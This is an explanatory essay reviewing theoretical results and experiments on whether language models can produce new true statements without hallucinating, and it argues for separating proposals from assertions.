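In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava prove a formal version of the argument. They build on the framework of Kalai and Vempala, who proved that calibrated models must hallucinate when facts are missing from the training data. Das and Srivastava ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements absent from its training data, and show that giving up calibration helps only if this rate falls to zero.

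In this framework, if a model learns from a sample of Wikipedia, any statement it makes that isn't in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it's true.

Hallucination implies innovation. In this framework, the training text is all true by assumption, so a model that writes a falsehood must have written something that wasn't in it.

The converse takes two assumptions. At most K statements are true, which is a tiny share of all possible statements, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Write |U| for the number of unseen statements, and suppose that the model gives some probability to one of them. Since at most K of them are true, the chance that this one is true is at most K/|U|. Therefore:

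P(the model hallucinates) ≥ 1 − K/|U|

There is also a bound on how often it hallucinates. For any δ between K/|U| and 1, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate · (1 − K/(δ · |U|))

Suppose there are a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, and δ is 1%. The bracket is then 0.9999. If 5% of the model's output is new, there is a 99% chance that at least 4.9995% of the output is false, which means almost everything new is false.

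This bound doesn't weaken as the training set grows, unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound under the same assumptions. More text alone therefore can't solve the problem as long as the model keeps writing things that aren't in its training data.

### The premise that rules out inference

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is hard to accept. A model asked to add 48,317 and 2,906 may well answer 51,223, even if that sum appears nowhere in its training text. On this assumption, 51,223 is no more likely to be right than 51,224. Similarly, if the training text includes the facts that a bridge opened in 1931 and closed in 1975, a model can work out that it was open for about 44 years, even if the text never includes that figure.

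Das and Srivastava also prove a weaker version, in which an unseen statement can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. The guarantee then becomes 1 − r · K/|U|. This version allows the training text to give mild hints about which unseen statements are true, but it fails if even one of them follows with certainty from that text. That statement's probability of being true is 1, while the average is at most K/|U|, so r must be at least |U|/K and the guarantee falls to zero.

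The theorem therefore applies to facts that nobody could infer, such as what a stranger ate for lunch, and not to the kinds of new statement people want from synthesis, such as sums, summaries and proofs.

The framework leaves out questions and abstentions, so it also can't represent a model that writes new statements when it can derive them and abstains otherwise.

The paper's experiments don't test inference either. Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models, which choose each word from the few before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that a human and four language models judged not to be reviews. But the judges only assessed whether a text could pass as a review, and a garbled text can fail that test without saying anything false. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on what is true might reduce hallucination while innovation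 continues.

### New strings that are always valid

A different theory shows that a system can keep producing new statements and eventually stop making mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between a presenter and a generator. Both know a numbered list of candidate languages. Each language is an infinite set of strings, which stands for the set of valid statements. The presenter secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the generator must name a string from that language that the presenter hasn't shown, and it gets no feedback on whether it was right.

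Their toy languages are evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers, some with a starting point and some running forever in both directions. Suppose the presenter shows 10 and 16. The spacing must divide 6, so 22, 28 and 34 belong to the language whatever its exact spacing and wherever it starts, if it has a start. The generator can name them safely without knowing whether the language also contains 13 or 4.

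Not every list is so convenient, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one method works for all of them. At step t, it does the following:

1. It takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack a string already shown.
2. Of the rest, it keeps each candidate that lies wholly inside every surviving candidate before it on the list.
3. It names a new string from the last candidate it kept.

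After some finite number of steps, the true language is always among those kept. Any candidate kept after the true language is contained in it, so every string the generator names from then on is valid. The generator may make mistakes before that point, and in general it can't determine when they have stopped.

This contradicts the claim that a process can't keep producing new truths without producing new falsehoods. The result differs from Das and Srivastava's because the candidates have structure. Every candidate that contains 10 and 16 also contains 22, so some unseen strings are more likely to be valid than others.

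### Covering the full range

The method avoids errors partly by being narrow. It might only ever name numbers from one small part of the language, like a chatbot that discusses only arithmetic. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) ask whether a model can also have breadth, meaning it can produce every valid string it hasn't seen.

A simpler set of number languages shows the difficulty. One candidate is 0 and everything above it, another is −1 and everything above it, and so on downwards. The last candidate is all whole numbers, negative and positive. The presenter shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues upwards. To produce the full range and nothing else, a generator must at some point settle on "0 and above", since that may be the true language. The presenter then shows −1 and continues upwards until the generator settles on "−1 and above", then shows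 −2, and so on forever. The true language is then all whole numbers, and the generator has repeatedly settled on a range that is too small. Including every negative number from the start would have made it wrong forever if the true language were "0 and above".

Kalavasis and colleagues prove a general version in which the examples are random rather than chosen by a hostile presenter. It covers every family of languages in which examples alone can't eventually identify the right one, and most interesting families are like this. For such a family, no model that writes one token at a time can be relied on to end up able to produce everything valid and nothing invalid, however many examples it sees and even if it's connected to a code interpreter.

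But a model can be very useful without being able to state every truth. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, therefore list the strings of the true language in a fixed order and measure breadth as the share of the first N that the generator ever names, as N grows. By this measure the conflict nearly disappears. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), a generator can guarantee a share of one-half for any family of languages that can be put in a numbered list, while making only finitely many errors. No generator can guarantee more, because it gets no credit for strings the presenter has already shown, and the presenter may take the other half. This limit comes from the scoring rule, not from a need to hallucinate.

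The best formal support for the synthesis argument comes from families of languages too large to put on a numbered list. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow the generator to make errors forever and limit only how often. They show that for any error rate above zero, some family requires at least that rate. So in some worlds, a system can't keep saying new things without a fixed share of errors. But such a family must include languages that no computer program could describe, because all programs fit on one numbered list. It is hard to see why the facts people ask a chatbot about would need such a family.

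These theorems give little information about how quickly a generator stops making errors. A generator that makes errors for a billion years and none afterward still succeeds in the limit, so neither the positive nor the negative results establish whether a reliable product is possible.

### What negative examples and feedback change

The problem with "0 and above" arises because the presenter shows only valid strings. If the generator also sees strings marked as invalid, −1 will eventually appear, labeled either valid or invalid. The generator can use the first candidate on its list that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the true one eventually conflicts with a label, so the generator ends up with the right language. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this gives both validity and full breadth for every family of languages that can be put in a numbered list. They take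 this as a theoretical reason for post-training, in which models learn from bad answers as well as good ones.

Feedback can also help when the generator asks for it. Suppose the two candidate languages are all strings and all strings of even length, and every example so far has had an even length. The generator can safely continue with even lengths, but it can't tell whether it is missing half the language. Asking whether one string of odd length belongs to the language would tell it which candidate is correct. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) shows that, for any finite family, a generator with f such questions needs no more examples than it would for the hardest sub-family with f fewer candidates.

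### Does reducing hallucination reduce creativity?

In practice, today's models might still lose creativity as they become more accurate. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence of this in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*. They asked two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to write stories from 50 sets of three words, once with instructions to be original and once without. They used the average difference between each model's activations with and without those instructions as a "creativity direction". They then pushed each model along this direction, or away from it, while it answered trivia questions and wrote stories.

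The surprise score in the table is the average distance in meaning between one sentence of a story and the next:

| Model | Steering | Trivia answers correct | Surprise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | away from creativity | 54.2% | 0.039 |
| Llama | none | 50.2% | 0.051 |
| Llama | towards creativity | 44.0% | 0.057 |
| Qwen | away from creativity | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| Qwen | none | 45.0% | 0.079 |
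| Qwen | towards creativity | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Glazer and colleagues also switched off small parts of each model that mattered for story writing, by replacing each part's output with its average. Several of these changes improved factual accuracy more than almost all of 200 random changes did. The creativity direction was similar to the direction that separates wrong answers from right ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 (1 would mean identical directions).

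This is good evidence that the two behaviours share mechanisms in these models, but the loss in surprise isn't proportional to the gain in accuracy. With half as much steering away from creativity, Qwen still answered 49.5% of the questions correctly, and its surprise score fell only to 0.072. That is nine-tenths of the accuracy gain from full steering, with a third of the loss in surprise. Surprise is also a crude measure, since a story that jumps about at random would score well on it.

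More importantly, a model doesn't need to be in a story-writing mode when it answers trivia, so a developer could steer it one way for fiction and another way for facts. Glazer and colleagues suggest designs that separate the two. Their result would support the synthesis argument more strongly if the same steering also stopped models from finding new true statements, but they didn't test this.

Other methods of reducing hallucination don't have a consistent effect on creativity. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected such methods to suppress it. They tried three of them on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the programming test, a model scored higher if its solutions used techniques absent from about 30 human solutions to the same problem. In the story test, it scored higher for less repetitive wording. The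 changes from each model's normal score were:

| Method | New techniques in programs | Variety in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification: the model questions its own draft and revises it | mostly up 2% to 4%, and by up to 12.5% in the smallest model | up 2% to 8% |
| DoLa: software subtracts the predictions of an earlier layer from those of the last | mostly down 0.5% to 2.5% | down 2% to 8% |
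| Retrieval | between down 5% and up 3% | not tested |

The methods had little effect on whether programs were correct and obeyed the constraints. If creativity depended on hallucination, Chain of Verification should have lowered creativity scores instead of raising them. However, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues didn't measure how much the methods reduced hallucination in their tests, so this is only weak evidence against a trade-off.

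Much also depends on how creativity is measured. *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025) measures it by the variety among a model's correct answers, so a false answer can never add to it. *CREATE* (2026) scores the chains of relations that models find between concepts, then recalculates the scores while requiring more of each chain to be true. The scores necessarily fell as the stricter filter removed chains. But when every link had to be true, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, while the open models' scores dropped much further. If new truths and new falsehoods always came in the same proportion, a strict filter would have lowered every model's score by about the same percentage.

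Training for creativity can still make a model less accurate. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), which trained models to make unusual associations, warns against using these models for medical advice or legal reasoning, because the added variety can reduce precision.

### New theorems without new falsehoods

The clearest counterexample to the synthesis argument comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the proof existed by 18 October and that a Lean version followed a day later.

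The theorem was new, so no model could have recited it from its training text. It is also true, because Lean verified the proof. The same process can therefore produce new truths as well as new falsehoods, and a check can remove the falsehoods and keep the truths.

This works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. By July 2026, someone using the model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

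Most subjects have no such checker. No program can determine why a firm failed or whether a drug will help a patient, and a clinical trial may take years. In these subjects a filter will let some false statements through, and a stricter one will also block true ones. This is a problem for any system that asserts every new idea it generates, but a model can offer a new idea without asserting it.

### Proposing and asserting

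Asserting a statement means presenting it as true, while proposing it means offering it as worth testing. An honest proposal is therefore not a hallucination, even if it turns out to be wrong.

*Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction* (Galitsky, 2026) makes a similar distinction but concludes that developers shouldn't try to eliminate hallucination entirely. In the paper's main example, an engineer asks whether a chemical reactor could regulate its own temperature without a control system. In the model's answer, hot spots moving along the catalyst would keep the temperature stable, which contradicts standard reactor theory. The engineer treats the answer as a hypothesis and checks it against the laws of heat and chemistry. The mechanism fails the check, but the work leads to a design that satisfies the constraints. In that design, the catalyst varies along the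 reactor and strips of conductive material spread the heat.

The false reply was useful, but the model didn't need to present it as fact. The engineer could have done the same work if the model had written "Could moving hot spots stabilise the temperature? I know of no reactor that works this way". A less careful engineer might have believed the original reply. Under Galitsky's method, software stores the idea as a candidate and tests it before anyone relies on it.

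The distinction between proposing and asserting does not excuse invented citations. A reference is useful only if the document already exists, so a model can't discover anything new by making one up. A model can propose looking for a trial on some subject, but once it gives authors, a journal and a page number, it has asserted that the article exists. Eliminating invented citations would therefore not prevent a model from saying anything new and true. The same goes for invented birthdays, court cases and most of the other errors that made hallucination notorious.

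A summary is a harder case because nearly all its sentences are new and the reader expects them all to be true. Marking them as proposals would defeat the purpose of a summary. But each sentence only has to follow from the source, so the model can write something new without guessing. If a report gives sales of 40 million one year and 50 million the next, "sales rose by a quarter" is new and follows from those figures. "Sales rose because of the new advertising" is a guess unless the report gives that cause, and adding "perhaps" wouldn't make it part of a faithful summary. Models still add such details, but synthesis doesn't require it.

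The distinction matters most for a medical hypothesis. Suppose a model suggests that an existing blood-pressure drug might slow a rare kidney disease. Nobody knows whether it will, and the suggestion may be valuable even if a trial later shows that it doesn't. But the claims supporting it should be true, for example that the drug blocks a certain enzyme and that the enzyme is overactive in these patients. A search or a specialist can often check those claims long before anyone can test the hypothesis.

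Proposals can also be bad without being false. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) cites a comparison in which ideas from language models ranked above human ones for novelty but below them for feasibility. If a model generates a hundred hypotheses and only one is worth testing, its output may contain no false assertions, but somebody still has to find the good one. A model could also misuse the distinction between proposals and assertions by putting "might" in front of everything, including facts that it should be able to state outright or look up.
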